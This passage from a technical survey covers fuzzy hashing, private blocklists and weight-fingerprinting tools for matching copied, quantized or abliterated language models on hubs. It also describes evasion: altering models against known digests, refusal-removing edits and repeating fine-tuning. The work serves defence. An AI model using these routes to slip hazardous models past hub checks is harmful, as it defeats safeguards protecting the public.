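ssdeep and sdhash offered less choice in Oliver and colleagues' test. Even when any score above 0 counted as a match, ssdeep found only 31.2 percent of the similar pairs and sdhash 37.1 percent, with false matches below 0.1 percent. Nobody could lower the threshold further without matching every file to every other. Oliver and colleagues were testing their own invention, however, and about 19 in 20 of their similar pairs were edited texts, not malware.

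In Tan's test, ssdeep did about as well as TLSH or better at the low false-match rates that matter for a blocklist, although Tan ranked TLSH higher based on the results across all thresholds. When about 5 percent of unrelated pairs matched, ssdeep found 62.5 percent of the same-named functions and TLSH found 47.9 percent. When 0.8 percent matched, both found about 32 percent. The best method was MinHash, which compares random samples of the short sequences in each item. It found 79.1 percent, with 6.6 percent false matches.

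These percentages apply to single pairs of files, but a blocklist compares every file with many entries. In Oliver and colleagues' test, the threshold of 30 produced one false match in 55,822 comparisons. At that rate, an innocent file compared with 1,000 entries would have about a 1.8 percent chance of matching at least one, so a hub with a million innocent uploads would wrongly flag about 18,000. At a threshold of 100, a list of fifty entries would flag 96 percent of innocent files. These estimates assume that each comparison is independent, which real files do not guarantee, but they show that a rate that seems small in a test can be far too high in use.

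Correct matches are also rare among the comparisons. At a threshold of 100, Tan's results amount to about 2,000 correct matches and 90,000 false ones. That error rate is acceptable for an analyst who wants suggestions about what an unfamiliar function might do, but a service that removes people's uploads needs much stronger evidence.

### Packing and deliberate changes

Packing defeats all three methods because they examine bytes, and a packer replaces nearly all of a program's bytes. The byte combinations in an encrypted program look random, so even TLSH, which counts them, captures little about the original program. Fuzzy hashes become useful again if the defender unpacks the files first.

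Packing can also cause false matches. Two unrelated programs may contain the same unpacking routine or installer, and a fuzzy hash may match them because of the part they share. In Vitale and colleagues' study, packers, installers and similar tools could explain up to 45 percent of the groups in which ssdeep or TLSH mixed different families. Many of the largest groups were mixed in this way. ShadowServer's test had already suggested that ssdeep could not reliably recognize the same malware in different packers.

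A malware author who knows how ssdeep works can change many characters of a program's digest with a few small, well-chosen edits, without packing the program. A random edit of the same size would change one or two. Jakobs and colleagues point out that the ssdeep software makes evasion easier. To save time, it compares two digests only if they share at least seven consecutive characters, and otherwise returns 0. Removing this rule would make evasion harder but slow down searches.

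Ordinary editing can have the same effect on ssdeep. Oliver and colleagues repeatedly altered the 13,426-line text of *Pride and Prejudice*. After 153 changes, ssdeep's score was 0, although the first change was on line 44. TLSH distances stayed between about 10 and 40 long after the ssdeep and sdhash scores had both reached 0.

### A similarity blocklist with private entries

Antivirus products commonly check files against a list on the company's server. The user's computer calculates a descriptor of a file, such as a fuzzy hash, and sends it to the server, which looks for a similar entry. This keeps the list up to date and hidden from users, but the company learns something about every file they check, including harmless ones.

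Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter (2026), in *Half-Moon Cookie*, present a protocol that hides both the file and the list. It has three participants: a server that holds the blocklist, a sender, who might be emailing a program, and a receiver. The protocol works as follows:

1. The sender and the server jointly compute a fuzzy hash of the file. They use a garbled circuit, a cryptographic method by which two parties can compute a result without showing each other their inputs. This keeps a dishonest sender from submitting the hash of some harmless file instead.
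2. They check, again without revealing their inputs, whether the hash is within a fixed distance of any entry on the list. If it is, the protocol stops.
3. If it isn't, the server adds a token for the file to a list of approved files. The token is tied to that file but does not reveal its contents.
4. Before opening the file, the receiver privately checks with the server that the token for this exact file is still on the approved list.

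The last step matters because the sender could swap the file after the check, or the company could discover in the meantime that the file is malicious. A signed certificate from the first check would not help in the second case. Civitai's daily re-check of models it already hosts deals with the same problem.

The server learns that somebody is checking a file, but not which one, and the sender learns whether the file passed. One entry can match many similar files, so the list can be much shorter than a list of exact hashes. Because a file only has to be within a set distance of an entry to match, the list will flag some harmless files and miss some malicious ones.

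Zhang and colleagues consider the sender's full check too slow to run when somebody wants to open a file. The receiver's check avoids the garbled circuit and is much faster, so one slow check by the sender can serve many receivers. The most direct design would compute the hash in one large garbled circuit. For an average email attachment of 194 kilobytes, that would take 231 times as long as the full check and use 43,505 times as much network traffic. A 14-gigabyte model is about 72,000 times larger than that attachment, so these figures are a poor guide to how long a check on a model would take.

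A model hub would not need most of this machinery, because it already has the uploaded file and can compute the fuzzy hash itself. It might still want to keep the list private. An uploader who had the listed digests could alter a model offline, measuring its distance from them after each change, until the distance was large enough to avoid a match. With a private list, the uploader would have to submit each attempt and would learn only whether the hub accepted it. The hub can limit attempts or investigate accounts that make many.

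### Fuzzy hashes of weight files

None of these evaluations included model weights, but what each method could find in a weight file depends largely on how the method works and how the file is laid out.

Byte-level similarity should recognize a re-saved file very well. Changing the version number in the header of a safetensors file will change at most two characters in the ssdeep hash, and usually only one. A longer header shifts all the arrays, but the cuts shift with them, as in the toy example. If a program saves the arrays in a different order, ssdeep's score may drop sharply, while sdhash should still find nearly all of the same 64-byte sequences.

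Hubs often split a large model into several files, and someone might join them or split them differently. ssdeep might still match a part to the whole if the part isn't too small, since Kornblum's picture fragments, each a little more than a third of the original, scored 54 and 65. Layers frozen during fine-tuning would also match.

Hubs already use a related technique to save disk space. Before spamsum, a network file system called LBFS cut files at places determined by their content to avoid sending blocks that the other computer already had. Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, cuts uploads the same way, into chunks of about 64 kilobytes, and stores identical chunks only once. A 14-gigabyte model has about 210,000 chunks, and after a small edit to the header, Xet needs to store only one or two new ones.

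A list of chunk hashes would identify models much more precisely than an ssdeep digest. ssdeep has at most 64 characters for the whole file, so each character would cover 200 to 400 megabytes of a 14-gigabyte model. Computing the digest would also take nearly five minutes at the roughly 49 megabytes a second that Jakobs and colleagues measured on real files.

But an even simpler option is for a hub to compute an exact hash of each array, which would find the same re-saved files and copied layers. Fuzzy hashing was useful for files whose internal structure the defender did not know or could not trust. It adds little beyond exact hashes for model files that a hub can open and read.

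#### Fine-tuned and edited weights

Fine-tuning is much harder for all these methods to handle because it makes small changes throughout the file. Pagani and colleagues note that methods that look for identical blocks often find no similarity when even small differences are spread through a file.

If a weight of 0.02 increases by 1 percent during fine-tuning, its two bytes in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, change from 3C A4 to 3C A5 in hexadecimal. Although this change is small, an ordinary hash of any piece that contains the weight will be completely different, just as it would be if the weight had changed from 0.02 to 500.

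This can happen even if some weights stay the same. Neighboring values in bfloat16 are between 0.4 and 0.8 percent apart, so very small updates can disappear when a program saves the model. The table shows the chance that a given piece of the file stays exactly the same if fine-tuning changes a certain share of the stored 16-bit weights, scattered at random.

| Share of weights changed | 64-byte sequence (sdhash) | 64-kilobyte chunk (storage) | Piece of 200 megabytes (ssdeep) |
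|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 4% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 72% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 billion | Practically zero | Practically zero |

ssdeep would fail even if fine-tuning changed one weight in a million, since each piece would still contain about 100 changed weights. A 64-kilobyte chunk survives only when the changes are extremely sparse. sdhash could still recognize a lightly altered model, but not one in which half of the weights had changed. Real changes may be concentrated in some arrays, which would leave more pieces intact than the table suggests.

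Abliterated models are a case of this kind. The usual edit changes only the matrices that write a layer's results into the data passed to the next layer. In a typical model with seven billion weights, these matrices contain roughly a third of the weights. Exact hashes of the unchanged arrays would therefore identify the original model. As with frozen layers, however, they would also match the original and its harmless derivatives, so a hub that wanted to block only the abliterated version would have to look at the changed arrays.

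Quantization leaves even less to match. A 4-bit file stores two re-encoded weights in each byte, along with scaling factors that the original did not have. It is also about a quarter of the original's length, which is near the limit of the size difference ssdeep can handle. A hub that listed the output of common conversion programs in advance would still miss a copy that somebody quantized with other settings or fine-tuned before quantizing.

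TLSH might give a different result because it does not need any long piece of the file to survive unchanged. Fine-tuning changes many individual bytes but probably has little effect on how often each combination of bytes occurs, so a fine-tuned model could be close to its parent. Unrelated models could be just as close, because most weights in a large model are small numbers near zero, and models saved in the same format tend to have similar mixtures of bytes. TLSH also discards the order of the weights, which distinguishes models with similar overall statistics. A low distance could therefore reflect only the number format and the general range of the weights. Quantization would change the mixture of bytes and the length of the file, and TLSH adds a penalty for the difference in length.

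## Similarity tests on model weights

Byte-level hashes are a poor way to recognize fine-tuned models because they don't distinguish a tiny change in a weight from a large one. A hub can avoid this problem by reading the stored numbers and measuring how much they have changed. It then needs a formula that turns millions of small differences into one score, and a cutoff above which the score counts as a match.

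### Cosine similarity

Write the weights of one model as a long list a, and the weights in the same positions of another model as a list b. The most common score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 if the lists are the same or one is a positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

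Suppose a model has only four weights, 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, and somebody quantizes it by rounding them to multiples of 0.25, which gives 0.5, −0.25, 0.75 and 0. The products of the matching weights add up to 0.25 + 0.075 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.925. The squares add up to 0.99 for the original and 0.875 for the rounded copy, so the cosine similarity is 0.925 ÷ √(0.99 × 0.875), or about 0.994. Rounding changed three of the four weights, one of them to zero, but the similarity is still close to 1 because the large weights dominate the sums and rounding changes them relatively little.

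In two unrelated models, positive and negative products of corresponding weights are about equally common and mostly cancel out. If the weights were random, the cosine would typically be within about 1/√n of zero, where n is the number of weights compared. For half a million weights that is 0.0014, so a hub can estimate the cosine of two large models from a small sample of their weights.

The score also gives a rough measure of how much a model has changed. If the change is unrelated to the original weights and its overall size is r times theirs, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²). Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, added random noise to the embeddings of Llama-3.2-3B, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Their results fit the formula. Noise a tenth as large as the weights gave a cosine of 0.995, and noise as large as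 the weights gave 0.707. The larger noise also reduced the model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 54.1 to 26.0 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

### Deviation curves and singular values

Cosine similarity works only if each weight has a counterpart in the other model. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, propose a coarser test that also works for models of different shapes. It uses the four matrices of the attention step, in which each layer of a language model determines how much each token should draw on earlier ones. They are called query, key, value and output. For each of them, the test does the following:

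1. Compute σₗ, the standard deviation of all the weights in the matrix at layer l. This gives a curve with one point per layer.
2. Normalize the curve by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its own standard deviation s, so that σ̂ₗ = (σₗ − μ)/s.
3. Compute the correlation between the curves of models A and B, which is the average over all layers of σ̂ₗ(A) × σ̂ₗ(B).

If the four layers of one model have standard deviations of 0.010, 0.014, 0.012 and 0.020, and those of another model are twice as large, the correlation between the two sequences is 1. If one model has more layers, the test interpolates the shorter sequence to match the length of the longer one.

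The curve leaves out nearly everything about a model. Four matrices in each of 48 layers give 192 numbers, even if the model has 14 billion weights. Curves from independently trained models can also look alike, because developers build and train their models in similar ways. An unrelated pair therefore doesn't score close to zero on this test, although it does with cosine similarity. Yoon and colleagues also warn that the test may not work for models with fewer than a billion weights.

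A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, stretching it by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the matrix's singular values, and they stay the same if somebody reorders the rows or columns. For example, swapping the rows of a matrix with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) leaves its singular values at 3 and 1. The cosine similarity between the two versions is 0, because no nonzero number is still in its old place.

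The internal order of a language model's weights is largely arbitrary, and a consistent reordering changes none of its answers. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that reordering reduced the cosine similarity between a model and its reordered copy to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B. Another test, which combines the weights so that their order cancels out, still gave both copies a score of 1.

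### What modelDNA does

On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the model that theirs came from, but the site neither requires nor checks this. Research cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) found that over 60 percent of models there name no parent. In July 2026, the two independent authors released a free tool that uses a model's weights to look for its parent. Their report on it has not been peer reviewed.

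For a safetensors file, modelDNA works as follows:

1. It reads the header to find the position of each array.
2. It selects 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights from each matrix it samples. The choice depends only on a fixed seed and on the matrix's role, layer and size, so two models of the same shape always give samples from the same positions.
3. It downloads only those blocks and a few small arrays. For a model with seven billion weights this takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes, instead of 15 gigabytes for the whole file.
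4. It computes cosines, deviation curves and the 32 largest singular values of some matrices. It also compares the small arrays that rescale data between steps.
5. It compares the results with stored fingerprints of 37 widely used base models, each of which takes up about 1.5 megabytes.

Quantized GGUF files pack a fixed number of weights into a fixed number of bytes, so modelDNA can calculate which bytes contain its sample. It downloads those bytes and converts them back to approximate full-precision values with the decoder from llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF files. The usual conversion to GGUF also reorders some rows in Llama-type models, and modelDNA reverses this so that the positions line up.

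Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B. modelDNA read 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file and gave a cosine of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. By the formula above, quantization had changed the weights by about 6 percent of their overall size. File hashes and fuzzy hashes failed in this case, but comparing the weights numerically easily matches the copy to the original.

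A statistical model then combines the signals to estimate, for each base model, the probability that the suspect derives from it. If modelDNA cannot compute a signal, it uses that signal's average across unrelated pairs instead. modelDNA returns one of eight verdicts.

| Verdict | When modelDNA gives it |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The weights are the same |
| Quantized copy | The weights are the same apart from their precision |
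| Fine-tune | The weights have moved moderately |
| Same lineage | The weights have moved further, as after long additional training |
| Likely merge | Base models from two different families both match |
| Same family, unresolved | The best probability is between 0.50 and 0.90, or two related base models are practically tied |
| No match | No base model in the database fits |
| Insufficient | There is too little usable evidence |

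The "unresolved" and "insufficient" verdicts are abstentions. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so they report a parent only if its probability is at least 0.90. Similar caution would make sense for a blocklist, since a false match would remove somebody's legitimate work.

They tested the tool on 15 models whose developers had documented the parent, with eight candidate parents for each. Two were cases that the tool was not designed to resolve, which left 13 true pairs. The authors added 107 hard negatives, which are pairs of models from different families. The tool ranked the right parent first for all 13 models, with probabilities of at least 0.943, and no negative pair reached 0.90. The highest scored 0.660. (The report describes the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty on this data, but 0.660 lies inside it.)

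A test that makes no errors in 107 attempts could still have an error rate of up to about 2.8 percent. This limit comes from the "rule of three". If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. The real limit may be higher, because the 107 pairs reuse the same few models and are not independent. By the same reasoning, a test that identifies all 13 true pairs could still miss about one derivative in five.

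The negative pairs were also easier than those a blocklist would face. Bin Adil and Aamir left out wrong parents from the same family as the true parent, such as version 0.3 of Mistral 7B for a model made from version 0.1, because the two versions are related. That is reasonable for a tool that looks for ancestry, but a hub that has banned one version and permits the other would need test results on those pairs.

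The two models left out of the score show gaps in modelDNA's coverage. SOLAR-10.7B's developer built its 48 layers from the 32 layers of Mistral 7B, and modelDNA returned "no match" because the layer counts differed. It abstained on a copy quantized with GPTQ, another common method, because it can't unpack that format. It also can't read models that are available only in older PyTorch files.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

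In July 2025 Yoon and colleagues, writing as Honest AGI, used deviation curves to accuse the Chinese company Huawei of copying. Huawei had presented Pangu Pro MoE as its own work. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its parts for each token. The group claimed that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model by Alibaba, and then trained it further. The correlations between the two models' curves were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927.

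Huawei denied this. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued about the figure of 0.927 for days, until somebody compared it with the scores of unrelated models. In the group's own comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. A correlation of 0.927 was still unusually high, but it was much closer to an ordinary result than it would seem to someone who assumes that independent models score zero.

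Pairs of models within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9, although many of them differ in size and Alibaba may have trained them separately. If a shared training recipe can produce a correlation of 0.9 without copying, then 0.927 is weaker evidence of copying, although Huawei and Alibaba presumably did not share a recipe. Twelve models give only 66 pairs, which is too few to say how often two independent models would reach 0.927 by coincidence.

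The paper also uses the Pangu case as evidence that the test works. Huawei said it had trained Pangu on about 13 trillion tokens, and the group concluded that the fingerprint survives even that much training. But this follows only if Pangu started from Qwen, and in a later comparison Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu among models of "unclear origin". Models with documented parents provide better evidence. For example, the curves of Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B nearly match those of the original.

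A hub that used such a test would need to publish each score with the background measured on the models it hosts. Bin Adil and Aamir built this into modelDNA because of the Pangu dispute. They also describe each result as statistically consistent with derivation and avoid accusing anyone of copying.

### After heavy training or pruning

Cosine similarity is reliable as long as a model has not changed much. Tang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with models that others had made from it, using cosine similarity, AttnDiff and their own method. The table shows some of the results. Pruning here means structured pruning, which removes whole rows and columns to make a model smaller.

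| Derivative of Llama-2-7B | Cosine of weights | AttnDiff | Trajectories (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 370 million tokens of further training | 0.9986 | 0.9987 | 0.9998 |
| Chinese-Llama-2, 13 billion tokens | 0.9276 | 0.9968 | 0.9995 |
| CodeLlama, 500 billion tokens | 0.5333 | 0.9864 | 0.9993 |
| Llemma, 700 billion tokens | 0.5081 | 0.9831 | 0.9995 |
| Pruned to 2.7 billion weights | 0.0299 | 0.9942 | 0.9095 |
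| Pruned to 1.3 billion weights | 0.0233 | 0.9903 | 0.8840 |

After 500 billion tokens, the cosine was only just above 0.5, the cutoff that Tang and colleagues used. After structured pruning it was practically zero, as if the models were unrelated, because the remaining weights had moved to new positions and the test compared the wrong pairs. Removing individual weights without moving the others lowered the cosine far less, and *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured cosines of about 0.96 after this kind of pruning. CodeLlama was also one of the 13 models in modelDNA's benchmark, and the tool found its parent, presumably because the other signals made up for the low cosine.

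AttnDiff and the trajectory method avoid the problem by running the model. AttnDiff uses 60 pairs of short texts that differ in a single word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each pair, it records how the model's attention shifts when the word changes, and summarizes the shift in each part of each layer with three singular values. It then tests whether the 60 pairs relate to one another in the same way in both models. For a model with seven billion weights, the procedure takes about five minutes on one high-end graphics card.

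Tang and colleagues feed a model 200 texts and follow its internal state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. They record how much each layer changes the state relative to the state's size, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the state has moved from where it started. These measurements depend on vector lengths and not on the order of the numbers, so reordering the model does not change them. The resulting fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes.

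In the main test, which had 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, the trajectory method classified every pair correctly at a cutoff of 0.5. Cosine similarity flagged none of the unrelated pairs but missed about 8 percent of the related ones. AttnDiff correctly rejected only 28.6 percent of the unrelated pairs, giving them an average score of 0.751.

AttnDiff reported that unrelated models scored below 0.22, but its more detailed results are less clear-cut. In a test with 36 related and 33 unrelated models, a cutoff of 0.25 found all the related ones, but the reported precision of 0.818 means that about eight unrelated models matched as well. At a cutoff of 0.90 there were no false matches, but eight related models were missed. The measure that AttnDiff uses to compare models may explain part of the conflict. Tang and colleagues showed that it can give random data a score of 0.976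 when there are few texts and many numbers per text, and that a corrected version gives 0.001. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and nobody seems to have repeated their comparison independently.

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, needs only the weights and still works if the columns have been reordered. It takes the embeddings of the tokens that two models share and computes the rotation that best maps one set onto the other. If the models are independent, this should look like a random rotation. If one model is derived from the other, the rotation should leave most columns in place or simply reorder them. The method measures this with a number c, which equals the number of columns n for a perfect match and stays near zero for unrelated models under any fixed ordering of the columns. The probability of a match this close arising by chance is at most about n! × e^(−c²/2),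 where n! accounts for every possible ordering of the columns.

To test this, Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embeddings of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained new ones from scratch with a different vocabulary. The embeddings have 896 columns, so c must exceed roughly 102 before the formula gives a probability below 1. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5, below that threshold. After 12 billion, it was 325.9, which gives a probability of about 1 in 10^20,800. MDIR also showed that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by the last 24, the case in which modelDNA found no match. On the public benchmark LeaFBench, MDIR classified every pair correctly, and deviation curves scored 99.6 percent.

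### A listed derivative and its permitted parent

If two models are so similar that coincidence is very unlikely, they share an ancestor, but a hub enforcing a blocklist often needs to know whether one is a copy of the other. Suppose a hub permits a general-purpose model, and somebody fine-tunes it to give detailed help with making a weapon, or edits it so that it no longer refuses such requests. The hub adds the modified model to its blocklist and wants to block copies of it. But the permitted parent is also an extremely close match for the listed model, as are thousands of harmless models made from the same parent.

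In modelDNA's benchmark, Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, an ordinary fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent. The tool found the right parent but classed the model as a quantized copy because the weights had changed so little. A cosine of 0.9998 corresponds to a change of about 2 percent, while 4-bit quantization changed Mistral 7B by about 6 percent.

If a hazardous fine-tune is as close to its parent as Nous-Hermes is to its own, the parent will match the blocklist entry better than a 4-bit copy of the hazardous model will. No cutoff could then flag the copy without also flagging the parent. A cutoff of 0.999 would flag the parent but not the copy, and a cutoff of 0.99 would flag both, along with every harmless model that has changed as little.

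Abliterated models are probably even closer to their parents, though this is a rough estimate because none of these papers reports a measurement for one. The usual edit removes one direction out of several thousand from the output of certain matrices. If there are 4,096 directions and the removed one carries an average share of the weights, each edited matrix changes by 1/√4,096, or about 1.6 percent. These matrices contain about a third of the weights, so the whole model changes by about 0.9 percent, and its cosine with its parent is about 0.99996. The real change could be larger, because the direction associated with refusals may carry more than an average share.

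If somebody quantized the abliterated model to 4 bits, its cosine similarity would be about 0.99800 with the listed version and about 0.99796 with the permitted parent. A hub could not base a removal on a gap of 0.00004 between two whole-model scores.

The methods that run the model don't solve this problem, and they may make it worse. Their scores stay high even after heavy further training, which makes them valuable but also makes them miss the changes that matter here. The trajectory method gave CodeLlama a score of 0.9993 with Llama-2-7B, although 500 billion tokens of further training had given it different abilities. Models quantized with GPTQ had an average score of only 0.88 with their originals, so this method too was more sensitive to a simple change of format than to extensive training.

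A similarity test that matches a whole model family is suitable if a hub bans a base model and everything made from it. The hub would also remove harmless derivatives, such as a version trained to translate, and whether that is acceptable is a policy question.

### Comparing the differences from the parent

If a hub knows the permitted parent, it can compare how the suspect model and the listed derivative each differ from that parent. Let p be the parent's weights, h the listed derivative's and s the suspect model's. The hub computes cos(s − p, h − p) instead of comparing s with h. Subtracting p removes what the family has in common and leaves only the changes each model's maker made.

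Take the four-weight model (0.50, −0.30, 0.80, 0.10) as the permitted parent, and suppose that the listed derivative is (0.52, −0.30, 0.78, 0.10).

| Suspect | Weights | Cosine with the listed model | Cosine of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed model after slight further training | 0.53, −0.30, 0.78, 0.11 | 0.9999 | 0.94 |
| The permitted parent | 0.50, −0.30, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.9996 | None, as there is no difference |
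| A harmless fine-tune of the parent | 0.50, −0.28, 0.80, 0.12 | 0.9992 | 0 |

The ordinary cosines are nearly identical, while the cosines of the differences are far apart.

Quantization weakens this signal but should not destroy it. Suppose the listed fine-tune differs from its parent by 2 percent and a 4-bit copy adds rounding errors of 6 percent. If the errors are unrelated to the fine-tuning, the cosine of the differences is about 2/√(2² + 6.3²), or 0.30. The abliterated model in the estimate above would score about 0.14. A 4-bit copy of the harmless parent contains only the rounding errors, so its score should be close to zero, give or take 0.0014 for half a million sampled weights. The first two scores are low, but they are at least about a hundred times the chance variation. In principle, subtracting the parent can distinguish cases that an ordinary cosine cannot.

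modelDNA already uses such differences to work out which models somebody has merged. The common merging methods add up the parents' weights in certain proportions. Fine-tunes of the same base are so similar that a direct calculation of the proportions gives mostly noise, so the tool first subtracts the shared base model p. It then finds the proportions β₁, β₂ and so on that best satisfy

s − p ≈ β₁(x₁ − p) + β₂(x₂ − p) + …

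where x₁, x₂ and so on are the models that may have gone into the merge. This worked well on merges with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had combined three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool calculated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For another merge, NeuralPipe-7B, whose proportions varied from layer to layer, the calculated curve for the attention matrices correlated with the published one at 0.999.

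These results support the idea, because the tool recovered small changes from a sample of the weights. A hub might also be able to find a listed model inside a merge, but it would then have to decide how large a share makes the merge hazardous. The tests used full-precision community models, with the candidates known in advance. They did not cover whether the differences can separate a hazardous derivative from harmless ones, or whether the method still works after quantization.

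Differences between fine-tunes are also less independent in practice than in the table. modelDNA scores a suspected merge by how much better a mixture fits than the best single parent, and an exact merge scores close to 1. An unmerged sibling of one of the candidates typically scores around 0.25, because adding any other relative improves the fit, so the tool requires a score of at least 0.30. Two of the three models in Monarch-7B had differences that correlated at 0.987, which can happen when models share part of their training history. Before choosing a cutoff, a hub would have to measure how similar the differences of ordinary fine-tunes are to one another, just as the Pangu dispute required a background for deviation curves.

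The method also depends on subtracting the right parent. Suppose somebody made the listed model from an "instruct" model, which is a base model that the developer has further trained to answer questions. If the hub subtracts the base model, most of the remaining difference comes from the developer's training, and the harmless instruct model will match the entry closely. A blocklist would need to record the immediate parent of every entry, but the uploader may not have named it, and Zhang and Goldstein say MDIR can't yet determine which of several related models is the closest relative. modelDNA reports a tie when two members of a family have nearly the same probability.

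Large later changes would hide the signal. If somebody trained the listed model until its weights had changed as much as CodeLlama's (about 160 percent), a 2 percent difference would give a cosine of about 0.01, well above chance but far below the similarity that ordinary relatives may show. Structured pruning would make the subtraction impossible, because the weights would no longer line up.

*RouteMark* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also defines a fine-tune as its difference from a shared parent, but looks for it in the merged model's behavior. The paper studies image models that contain several fine-tunes and a router, a component that determines how much of each to use. Each fine-tune responds most strongly to the kind of image its maker trained it on, and this pattern serves as its fingerprint. The method needs a router, so it doesn't work on models merged by simple averaging.

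Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that published evasion attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust. Somebody could also repeat the harmful fine-tuning on the permitted parent model with other data, which would change the weights differently but might produce the same abilities. A model trained from scratch on another model's outputs shares no weights with it, so comparing their weights would find no match.

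## Heuristic rules and learned classifiers

Hashes and weight comparisons can only match a file to something already on a list. Antivirus companies also had to deal with malware that nobody had reported yet, so they began using heuristic detection, which means judging files by their suspicious features.

### Points and thresholds

WeLiveSecurity (2010), a blog run by the antivirus company ESET, lists features that a heuristic scanner might check for. A program might try to copy itself into other programs, write directly to the disk, stay in memory after it finishes, decrypt itself when it runs, or wait for instructions over a network connection. Some features are worth more points than others, and the scanner raises an alarm if a program's total reaches a threshold.

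Suppose a scanner gives a program 6 points for copying code into other programs, 3 for writing directly to the disk, 3 for decrypting itself and 2 for staying in memory, with a threshold of 8. A disk repair tool that writes directly to the disk and stays in memory gets 5 points and passes. A new virus that decrypts itself and copies itself into other programs gets 9, so the scanner catches it without a signature. But a legitimate packed updater that inserts code into other programs might also get 9.

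No single feature is enough to identify malware because, as ESET's *What are heuristics* explains, malicious programs can do only what legitimate programs are also allowed to do. Symantec calls adding up points an old-fashioned approach and describes nearly all later engines as rule-based. A rule might flag a program only if it both decrypts itself and opens other programs for writing.

Analysts first set the points by hand, and later calculated them from samples. A feature that appears in 200 of 250 malicious files and 10 of 250 harmless ones is strong evidence that a file is malicious, but a feature that appears in 200 of each doesn't help tell them apart, even if it looks suspicious. Virus Bulletin's *Improving heuristics* (2008) describes a system of this kind that gives each file a likelihood score between 0 and 1. Its tests showed that adding features doesn't always improve detection.

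### Family signatures and YARA rules

A generic signature is a pattern that many versions of one malware family share. Versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 of the Chernobyl virus, for instance, differed mainly in the date on which they did their damage, so a single 24-byte signature detected all three.

Analysts now often write such signatures in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files. A rule contains notes about its author and purpose, a list of strings, and a condition that determines which strings a file must contain. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) gives a joke example for a "Time-Wasting Virus". The rule flags any file that contains "I'll fix it later", the address of YouTube's short videos or "Just one more coffee", so it would flag a novel containing the last phrase. If the condition required all three strings, the rule would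 not flag the novel, but it would also miss a new version of the virus that lacked one of them.

Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues collected 8.4 million rules from 1,853 public repositories and found that only about 94,400 were distinct. The rest were copies, and a correction to the original doesn't reach them. The median delay between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in another repository was 4.2 years.

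They then tested the 14,595 rules that at least three repositories shared. An automatic checker of how well rules are written gave them an average score of 99.45 out of 100, but the scores were a poor guide to how well the rules worked. One rule, meant to find base64-encoded text, produced 1,337 false positives on a collection of about 2,000 harmless programs, while others detected malware with no false positives. If several hubs each kept their own copy of a hazardous-weights blocklist, mistakes could survive in the same way. To prevent this, the hubs would need to take updates, including deletions, from one maintained source.

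Programs can also write YARA rules. *AutoPYara* (2026) presents one such program and reports that its rules matched around 1 percent of harmless files in some configurations, although practical use requires a rate close to zero.

### Simple disguises in 2003

In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* (2003), Christodorescu and Jha tested how well three commercial scanners, Norton AntiVirus 7.0, McAfee VirusScan 6.01 and Command Antivirus 4.61.2, detected slightly altered copies of known viruses. The four viruses were Chernobyl, Hare, z0mbie-6.b and f0sf0r0. Hare had already peaked in 1996 and Chernobyl in 1998. The researchers inserted instructions that do nothing and rearranged the code, adding jumps so that it still ran in the original order.

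All three products detected all four original viruses and missed all four altered ones. Do-nothing instructions alone were enough to make Norton miss Chernobyl. A signature that allowed gaps would have caught that version, but rearranged code is harder to match.

The researchers' own tool, SAFE, mapped the paths a program could take and compared them with a template of the virus. The template ignored unnecessary jumps and matched whichever registers the virus used. SAFE found all eight files, though the researchers had designed both the disguises and the tool. The test shows how weak three products were in 2003 and can't be used to judge current ones.

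### Classifiers trained on file features

A machine-learning classifier extends point scoring. It is trained on thousands of measurements from each of many labeled files and learns which combinations indicate malware.

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, published a large collection for training and testing such classifiers. It describes each Windows program with 2,568 numbers, including the file's size and randomness, the frequency of each byte, header fields, details of any digital signature and matches to 76 kinds of text string. The researchers built the collection as follows:

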